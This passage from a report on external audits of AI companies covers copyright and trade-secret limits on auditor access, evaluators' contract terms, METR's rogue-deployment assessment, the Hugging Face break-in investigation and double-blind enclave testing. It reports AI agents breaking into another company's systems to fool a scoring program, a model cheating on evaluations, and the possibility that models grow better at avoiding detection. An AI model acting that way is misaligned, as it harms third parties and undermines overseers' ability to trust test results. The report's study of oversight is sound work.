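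- In June 2025, a judge ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but wrote that such copying would often be illegal.
- In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 summaries from a competitor's database. The court noted that the tool could not generate text, which set the case apart from those about chatbots.

The largest question, whether the training was fair use, is before a New York court handling about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties have asked the judge to decide it without a trial, and he had not ruled by mid-November 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In December, an appeals court revived two other media companies' claims against OpenAI (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

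Publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The authors' lawyer in the Anthropic case described $3,000 as four times the legal minimum per work, which puts the minimum at about $750. If OpenAI lost on every work and each qualified for that minimum, it would owe about $8.1 billion.

A confidentiality agreement stops the auditor from talking to a newspaper, but it does not remove the legal risk, because a court can still order the auditor to hand over notes. The audit also creates new evidence. A claimant can use an expert's one-page statement that a dataset contains pirated books much more easily than the dataset itself, which holds several trillion words. AI Central reports that roughly 125 copyright cases against AI developers are active and that most now depend on how the company acquired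 the works. An auditor who checks where training data came from would examine the records of those acquisitions.

Copyright is therefore a reason that applies even to a confidential auditor, though it does not justify refusing every audit. An auditor looking for documents about pathogens does not need to know where the company got its novels. Courts can also keep evidence confidential. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes a brief whose full text is under seal and whose public version is redacted.

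The test shows that the company's fear is realistic, but not that the law should protect it. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may keep datasets private to defend themselves against copyright liability. If a company broke the law, its wish to hide that is a poor reason to limit an audit.

### Contracts, personal data and hazardous material

A company that licenses a newspaper's archive may promise not to show the archive, or disclose its price, to anyone else, and that promise can cover auditors. But the company can ask for an exception for auditors when it negotiates the contract, and if it cites the contract as a reason to withhold something, it should have to identify the clause. Stanford CRFM gives credit to developers that say a contract forbids them to reveal what they pay for data. Anthropic cited competition rather than a contract. Restrictive clauses may become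 more common, since Reason expects AI companies to license more material after the settlement.

Some developers also have data from their other services, as Meta has from Facebook and Instagram. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may hinder developers from transferring such data privately as well as from publishing it. Personal data is therefore a reason not to send a whole dataset to an auditor, even a trustworthy one, but a weaker reason not to show the auditor selected records with the names removed.

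Training data may contain abusive or dangerous material that would cause harm if it became public. This is mainly a reason not to publish the data, and an auditor may need to see the material to judge the risk. The company can reasonably insist that the auditor be qualified and handle the data securely.

### Know-how and staff who move to rivals

AI companies compete partly through better methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On this estimate, a rival that learned eight months' worth of improvements could train an equally good model with half the computing power. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design but left GPT-4's out of its report on that model, citing "the competitive landscape".

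A confidentiality agreement protects documents fairly well, because taking files leaves traces and the owner can sue. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software behind the data centres where Google trains its AI models.

Controlling what people remember is much harder. Suppose an evaluator learns that a company filters its data in an unusual order and gets better results. A year later she joins a competitor and suggests the same order, perhaps without remembering where she got the idea. She has taken no files, and her former client would struggle to prove anything. Apollo Research concedes that, under its own proposal for inspecting training, a person could pass on such details in a few sentences.

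The shortage of qualified evaluators makes this worse, because the same few organisations work for competing companies. METR, for example, has reviewed work by both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator who has seen how one company solved a problem cannot forget the solution while advising another. Hurel and colleagues suggest non-compete clauses to protect intellectual property, but these could make evaluators even harder to recruit.

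None of the cases in Hurel and colleagues' report involves an evaluator who took a client's methods to a rival. The Google case concerns an employee. The training methods an auditor would see might also be less valuable than companies believe. Still, the argument is more specific than calling information "proprietary", because it explains how a secret could get out even if everyone keeps to the contract. It counts most against showing an auditor detailed methods, and little against showing test results or a log of safety decisions.

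### Other outsiders already see company secrets

Supporters of audits reply that companies routinely show their secrets to outsiders. Financial auditors read unpublished accounts and contracts. Potential buyers examine a company's technology and legal problems before making an offer. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their computer systems, learn how to break in. A criminal could use a penetration tester's report, but companies still commission them because they want to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

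Some outside auditors see nearly everything. Gomez and colleagues describe how Monzo, a British bank, had outsourced its entire internal audit in 2018 and brought most of it in-house by 2024. There are also legal precedents. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) report in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that the EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors of the largest online platforms access to source code, and that outside assessors of high-risk medical devices often review algorithms and training data. Medical data are often both private and valuable, so the medical example weakens any AI company's claim that its training data are too private or too valuable for any outsider to see.

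The comparison with a bank's ledgers works less well for weights. The ledgers only record the bank's business, but a thief who copies a model's weights even once has the model itself.

An AI company can trust an auditor's honesty and still reasonably doubt the security of the auditor's computers. Tlaie and Farrell warn that states pose a significant risk when outsiders evaluate a model remotely. Large AI companies worry about foreign intelligence services despite spending heavily on security, and a small research organisation is unlikely to keep those services out. Gomez and colleagues add that fully outsourcing an audit requires the widest sharing of sensitive information, which may not be feasible for frontier developers.

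Security is a strong reason not to let model weights leave the company, but it does not rule out letting an auditor examine them on site. Gomez and colleagues note that internal auditors already work within the company's secure systems. An outside auditor could do the same, though the supervision needed to protect the weights might also restrict the audit.

Companies have sometimes protected their secrets by showing auditors less. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence. METR's conclusions therefore depended on those answers being true.

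### When the secret is also the evidence

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with two sets. *P* is the information the company wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R* is the information the evaluator needs from the company. A privacy problem exists when the sets overlap (*P* ∩ *R* is not empty); otherwise, the audit can go ahead without a dispute. Evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions that a company could use for training, so the problem can run in both directions.

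Careful design can remove some of the overlap between what auditors need to know and what companies want to keep secret. An auditor needs to know whether the model under test is the one customers will use, but a precise description of the version might reveal how the company built it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier. They also mention that a company might be vague about versions so that it can show auditors a model that scores well on safety and sell customers a different, more useful one.

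Other conflicts are harder to resolve through audit design. For example, a model's raw reasoning may reveal a plan to cheat, but it is also what a competitor would most want for distillation. Giving the auditor a summary would protect the company better, but the summary might omit the plan.

The version without refusal training, which auditors need for measuring dangerous abilities, is likewise the one that would do most harm if it leaked.

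Training data can also be essential to understanding a test result. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the training data included some of the many TikZ drawings of animals that people have posted online.

The same doubt arises when a model gives instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure. It may have repeated a document, and removing that document from the next model's training data might help. Or it may have derived the procedure from general knowledge of biology, which would be much harder to remove. To find out which happened, an auditor has to search the training data, and may learn a good deal about how the company selects it.

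The conflict is sharpest over the practice tasks and scoring programs used in training. These can be among a company's most valuable methods, but they can also show that the company rewarded its model for cheating. A company could refuse to share them as proprietary whether it was protecting a brilliant new training method or hiding an embarrassing fault, and an outsider couldn't tell which without seeing the material.

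## What have outside evaluators been allowed to see and to publish?

AI companies and outside evaluators agree case by case on what the evaluator may examine, how long the work may take and who controls the published text. These terms have changed a good deal since 2024, and not all of the changes have favoured the evaluators.

### Testing without an invitation

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but as of mid-2024 it seemed to have had no pre-release access to any model since. In 2024, Google gave several outside groups black-box access to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and let them turn off its safety filters.

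Most other outsiders could test only released products, and the companies' terms of service often forbade such testing. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues warned in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta could suspend or even sue researchers who tested their models for dangerous answers. The rules deter honest researchers but don't stop criminals from looking for the same flaws.

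In a 2024 open letter, researchers asked companies for two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not use laws such as the US law against computer hacking to sue researchers who tested its models in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts. The protections would cover only researchers who obeyed the law and followed established rules for reporting flaws.

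It is hard to tell a researcher who asks a chatbot for malware from a criminal who does the same. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested that independent reviewers could help tell them apart. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over who counted as acting in good faith. OpenAI had seen an early draft of the proposal and widened its own protections to cover academic research on model safety.

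A safe harbour would let many more people test a product, which would help with questions that an auditor can answer by running enough queries. It would not give them access to unreleased models or a company's internal records. To see those, an evaluator needs an invitation and usually has to sign a contract.

### What evaluators sign

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers and describes what the testers of GPT-5 received. They had secure access to early checkpoints and some of OpenAI's own test results, and those working on biology and computer security could test versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's raw reasoning. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to retain data from the tests, which helps evaluators keep their questions secret.

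According to one excerpt of the terms, testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The excerpt defined confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs and anything the tester discovered by using them.

Suppose an evaluator tests both the version that customers will get and a version without refusal training. When OpenAI launches the product, the first version stops being an unreleased model. OpenAI never releases the second, so the evaluator's findings about it remain confidential. The evaluator therefore has least freedom to publish the results that only special access could produce. (Another excerpt lifts the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.)

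One excerpt made the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it could not tell readers about the restrictions without OpenAI's consent.

OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that confidentiality agreements allowed it to share non-public information. It offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the result.

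OpenAI has sometimes asked outside assessors to review its methods rather than run their own tests. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside organisations had the resources to repeat this, so assessors reviewed the procedure and recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Readers could therefore see where the two sides disagreed, which is unusual among these cases.

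Evaluators have also complained about time. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI was giving safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models. Testers of GPT-4 were given six months. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and relied on automated tools and tests of nearly final models. Charnock and colleagues ask for at least 20 working days even at their lowest level of access.

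A few evaluators now have more regular access to models' reasoning. METR and Apollo have used it to test OpenAI's models since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). But in April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, still described black-box access as typical for outside evaluators. The cases below are exceptions, and METR was the evaluator in the first three.

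### Four companies show METR their internal models

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. Testing a released product could not have answered this, because the question concerned unreleased models and the companies' internal safeguards.

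The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

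METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements but acknowledged its compromises. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved the release of its information, so it could read its private report and then leave. Four companies took part to the end, but another with worse results could have dropped out without readers knowing.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to the main assessment.

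METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A reader commented beneath the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems fair for a voluntary scheme. But METR stands by its conclusions, and it could easily have published the report without describing these compromises.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: approval by OpenAI's lawyers

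METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI again had the right to approve METR's post, which its communications and legal staff had to review before publication.

METR could use the final version of the model and a "railfree" version through an API, and it could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up the tests and updated some of its answers from the risk report. METR tried to measure how long a task the model could complete, but the model cheated so often that METR considered the result unreliable.

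METR's informal understanding was that OpenAI would check the evaluation for confidential information but not interfere with its conclusions about risk. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

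A right like this may influence the evaluator even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator knows while writing that the company could. Readers cannot tell whether the evaluator was influenced, and the evaluator may not be sure either.

METR also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved less, it might have become safer or merely better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that finding out which would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, and evaluators do not get that in an ordinary pre-release test.

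### The Hugging Face investigation as an audit

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI announced that METR would assess the agents' behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR's resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the most detailed public example of outsiders examining a serious incident at an AI company.

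The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only for testing?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
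3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and if so, how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The other six resemble questions that METR had just proposed for investigating any incident of this kind. The investigators did not examine three topics from that proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it.

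The agreement also ruled out judging OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out similar behaviour in training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

**Getting a complete set of records took three visits.** The original plan was to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators received about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and had questions about how OpenAI had chosen them. OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August and explained that it had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that can miss agents that played a different part. On the last visit, two days in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any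 agent that had used the agents' main message board. Some were already in the earlier set, so the total was about 1,300.

To check whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, though many transcripts had gaps.

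This was possible because OpenAI had handed over the messages as well as the transcripts. With only the first 285 transcripts, the investigators would have struggled to estimate how much was missing. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI provided more data several times when they asked. They also spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

**The investigators could not run the main model.** An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for most or all of the rest. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had taken part in a break-in. It meant that the investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not rerun the model to see what it would do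 if the task or instructions changed.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for the three investigators to read in six days. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. One described a plainly deceptive action without making the deception clear. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

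The investigators relied on AI from the company whose model they were examining to summarise the evidence, which made their review less independent. They judged that the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. More time and a choice of models from other companies would have reduced the problem, though another company's model might also make mistakes.

**OpenAI could redact any non-public information.** METR and OpenAI had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. The private report had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used.

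The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments. They add that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

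The access still led to a finding that outsiders would have been unlikely to reach. The Decoder, describing Hugging Face's own analysis of the attack, reported that the agents' goal was to steal the answers to their test. After reading the agents' reasoning, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would therefore not remove the motive for a similar attack.

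A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions during a busy period.

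Both views have some merit. The investigators had strong evidence about what the agents did and how they reasoned, and OpenAI gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. But accident investigations usually try to find the cause and check that the accident won't happen again, and the agreed scope excluded much of that. OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it in advance, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

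### The promises of September and the evaluators' conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise and spoke of "employee-like access". According to Reuters, Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

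The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, responded with an open letter on 18 September. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its main conditions:

- Evaluators have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors.
- They can speak to the board and the company's other governing bodies.
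- They are free to publish their results.
- The company may not pressure them or retaliate against them.
- Each company brings in several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among the first signatories, and more than 200 researchers had signed by October. Some of the organisations behind the letter hope to do this work themselves, so they have an interest in generous terms. Even so, most of the conditions are based on experience. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the evaluators might not have needed three visits to get all the transcripts if they had had the same access to data as an internal assessor.

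Access to the board would also help. Evaluators usually report serious problems to staff whose work depends on the model's release. Directors can overrule those staff, and they could act on a finding that the company will not allow the evaluator to publish.

### Who controls the report?

Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought considerable control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

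The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would make some of the few qualified evaluators unavailable to other companies, and an observer would make it harder for employees to speak openly with evaluators.

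**Anthropic replied that this was not an accurate account of all its discussions.** It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides had established a working relationship.

OpenAI replied that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

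The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to judge how far the companies' demands went. But the claim is plausible, because OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025 required written approval before publication. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, since the company kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. New evaluators are also the most likely to notice something that familiar ones have stopped questioning.

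OpenAI's distinction between approving a report and redacting it gives evaluators limited protection. A company that can only redact a report cannot suppress a conclusion just because it dislikes it, but it can remove the evidence, so that readers have to take the conclusion on trust. Another source, who knew of the companies' past dealings, told Reuters that the overlap between secrets and evidence can lead to arguments and redactions.

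### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its embedded evaluations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

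The terms differ considerably between the four.

- **Apollo Research** has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, with access to selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions during training, and the monitoring systems.
- **METR** will carry out two assessments, one of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and one of monitoring. Both concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. The published terms refer only to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements".
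- **Transluce** will examine OpenAI's own tests of alignment and look for gaps and possible improvements. According to Mother Jones, it can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse models during training and help to correct unwanted behaviour. It describes its access as "deep" without saying much more. It will publish findings, but the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers.

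Goodfire will help improve the same models it reports on, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. It may still do a lot to make the models safer.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess. Roughly, they are that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The first claim goes beyond what METR could examine after the Hugging Face incident. Apollo's access also covers at least part of each tier in its own proposal for assessing training runs.

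Apollo will publish two reports, which will include questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are clearer than the informal understanding METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

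A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo in conversation. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that colleagues ignored an alert from a monitoring system, Apollo might check the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and Apollo from repeating a mistake, but it works badly when the only evidence is an employee's memory.

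OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team, so an employee with a serious complaint about the company may prefer to stay silent.

### Was this the access that Altman promised?

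Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's outside assessors had too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders see what they are missing, and that even a real employee would be in a strange position if they had no Slack and could talk only to approved colleagues.

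Mother Jones reported that OpenAI often has to approve each member of an assessor's team, and that it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

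OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting a company statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

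A reasonable argument for narrow access is that an assessor who could read every message would also see plans for products unrelated to safety. But an assessor who sees only what is relevant to an agreed question cannot easily discover that it was the wrong question. OpenAI could have argued openly for narrow access in September. Instead, it promised employee-like access, which the November terms do not provide.

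thezvi considers the agreements a real advance as well as a broken promise, and credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody had forced it to. OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's promise. thezvi took this as a sign that the company might be retreating from it, but hoped that the pilot would lead to fuller access.

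### The cases side by side

| Case | What evaluators could see | Time | Main exclusions | Control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvited testing, 2024 | The public product | Until the company closed the account | Unreleased models and internal records | The researcher, at the risk of a ban or lawsuit |
| OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | Early checkpoints; for some, raw reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards | Varied | Most non-public information, by default | OpenAI approved publications in writing |
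| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models at four companies, raw reasoning, answers about internal use | One month | Information that companies did not clear for release | METR, but companies could redact or silently withdraw |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning, questionnaire answers | Not published | Deep access to internal systems | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it |
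| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | Six days | The main model, causes in training, safeguards, remedies | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, intervention records, approved staff | Four months | Slack; other staff unless OpenAI is involved | Apollo, but OpenAI may request confidential redactions |
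| METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Different for each; METR and Goodfire will study training runs | Not published | For METR, parts of its own proposal; for Transluce, anything not approved in advance | Goodfire will publish findings; detailed terms not published |

Evaluators have gained access to more of what they need. In 2024 most of them could only query a finished product, and by the end of 2026 a few had permission to examine how a company trained its models. Companies have also given up some control over the wording of reports, although the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows that the change has not been steady.

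Companies have given up much less control over the investigation than over the report. In the later cases, the evaluator could work only on the questions the company had agreed to, with the records and people it had agreed to make available. These limits can matter more than editing. The Hugging Face investigators found OpenAI's redactions mostly tolerable, but even an unredacted report could not have explained how training had produced the behaviour, because they had agreed not to investigate that question.

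Most of these cases involve OpenAI, METR or both, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. OpenAI attracts much of the criticism partly because it has given evaluators access and published some of the terms, while companies that admit no evaluators have no terms to criticise.

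## Can a model be audited without handing over its weights or data?

Agreements between AI companies and evaluators rely on trust that the evaluator will keep the company's secrets and that the company will present the right model and not misuse the test questions. Engineers and cryptographers are trying to replace some of this trust with technical guarantees. By late 2026 they had a working method for one kind of test but had made less progress with training data.

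### Both sides have something to hide

An evaluator who tests a closed model usually sends questions to the company's computers, where they arrive as readable text. If the company stores the questions and they end up in the training data for its next model, that model may score well only because it has already seen them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions for roughly half of the 31 language models it examined. It also cites a 2026 study in which leaks inflated the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

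An evaluator's test questions can leak to the company by accident. Companies sometimes promise not to log the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify this. For that reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves, so a government evaluator may not be free to share them.

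Even knowing how a test works can help a company cheat. Volkswagen's cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran differently on the road. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that cheating would have been harder if Volkswagen had not known the procedure in such detail.

The company still has to guard its weights against theft. It doesn't need to read the test questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, and the simplest way to check is to read the questions as they come in.

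Keeping the evaluators' methods secret from the company can also weaken the audit. After METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, but think companies could give most of the same help by providing better access and information.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

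In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced a test in which neither side had to reveal its secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe it as the first of its kind on a proprietary model of this class. Five organisations took part:

- Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the test ran in its cloud.
- MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, supplied questions from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety test. No model had ever processed them.
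- AVERI ran the test with those questions, which covered topics such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.
- OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that the parties used to submit and approve code.

The audit ran the model on the questions inside a secure enclave. Without an enclave, a cloud company could in theory read whatever its computers are processing, or run a different program from the one the customer requested. An enclave is meant to prevent both. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into it. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so anyone who inspects the memory finds only scrambled data.

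The chip also computes a hash of the software it is running, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs the hash with a key derived from its secret numbers, and this signed report is the attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let outsiders check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

This protects a customer from the cloud company, but a double-blind test must also protect two users of the same machine from each other. Trask and colleagues describe the following procedure.

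1. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code for the test.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
3. Each party asks for an attestation and checks which software is running.
4. If necessary, each provides a fake version of its model or questions, so that the other can write and try out code.
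5. Both upload their code and their real, encrypted material.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code only when both have approved it, and sends the result to whichever party or parties they have chosen.

Step 6 is difficult because the code may also contain trade secrets, so the design lets each party black out passages. A program then checks that the hidden passages use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can accept hidden passages without exposing the questions to Google.

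OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. In AVERI's test, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few figures, according to MINT Research. Nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

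### What changed since 2024

OpenMined had tried a smaller version with Anthropic and the UK AISI in 2024. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret one, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. A failure of the enclave would therefore not have exposed either side's secrets.

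The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The institute doing the evaluation could also see the model's architecture. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could see the institute's test code.

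In 2026, the participants put real secrets into the enclave for the first time. Google's security and legal staff had to agree to this, and their agreement was arguably a bigger step than any change in the technology.

### Where the evaluators still had to trust Google

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and it fit on one NVIDIA H100 chip. The largest models need a cluster of many chips, and nobody has yet run a double-blind test on one. The researchers who ran the 2024 trial warn that the timing of messages between chips might reveal information about the model.

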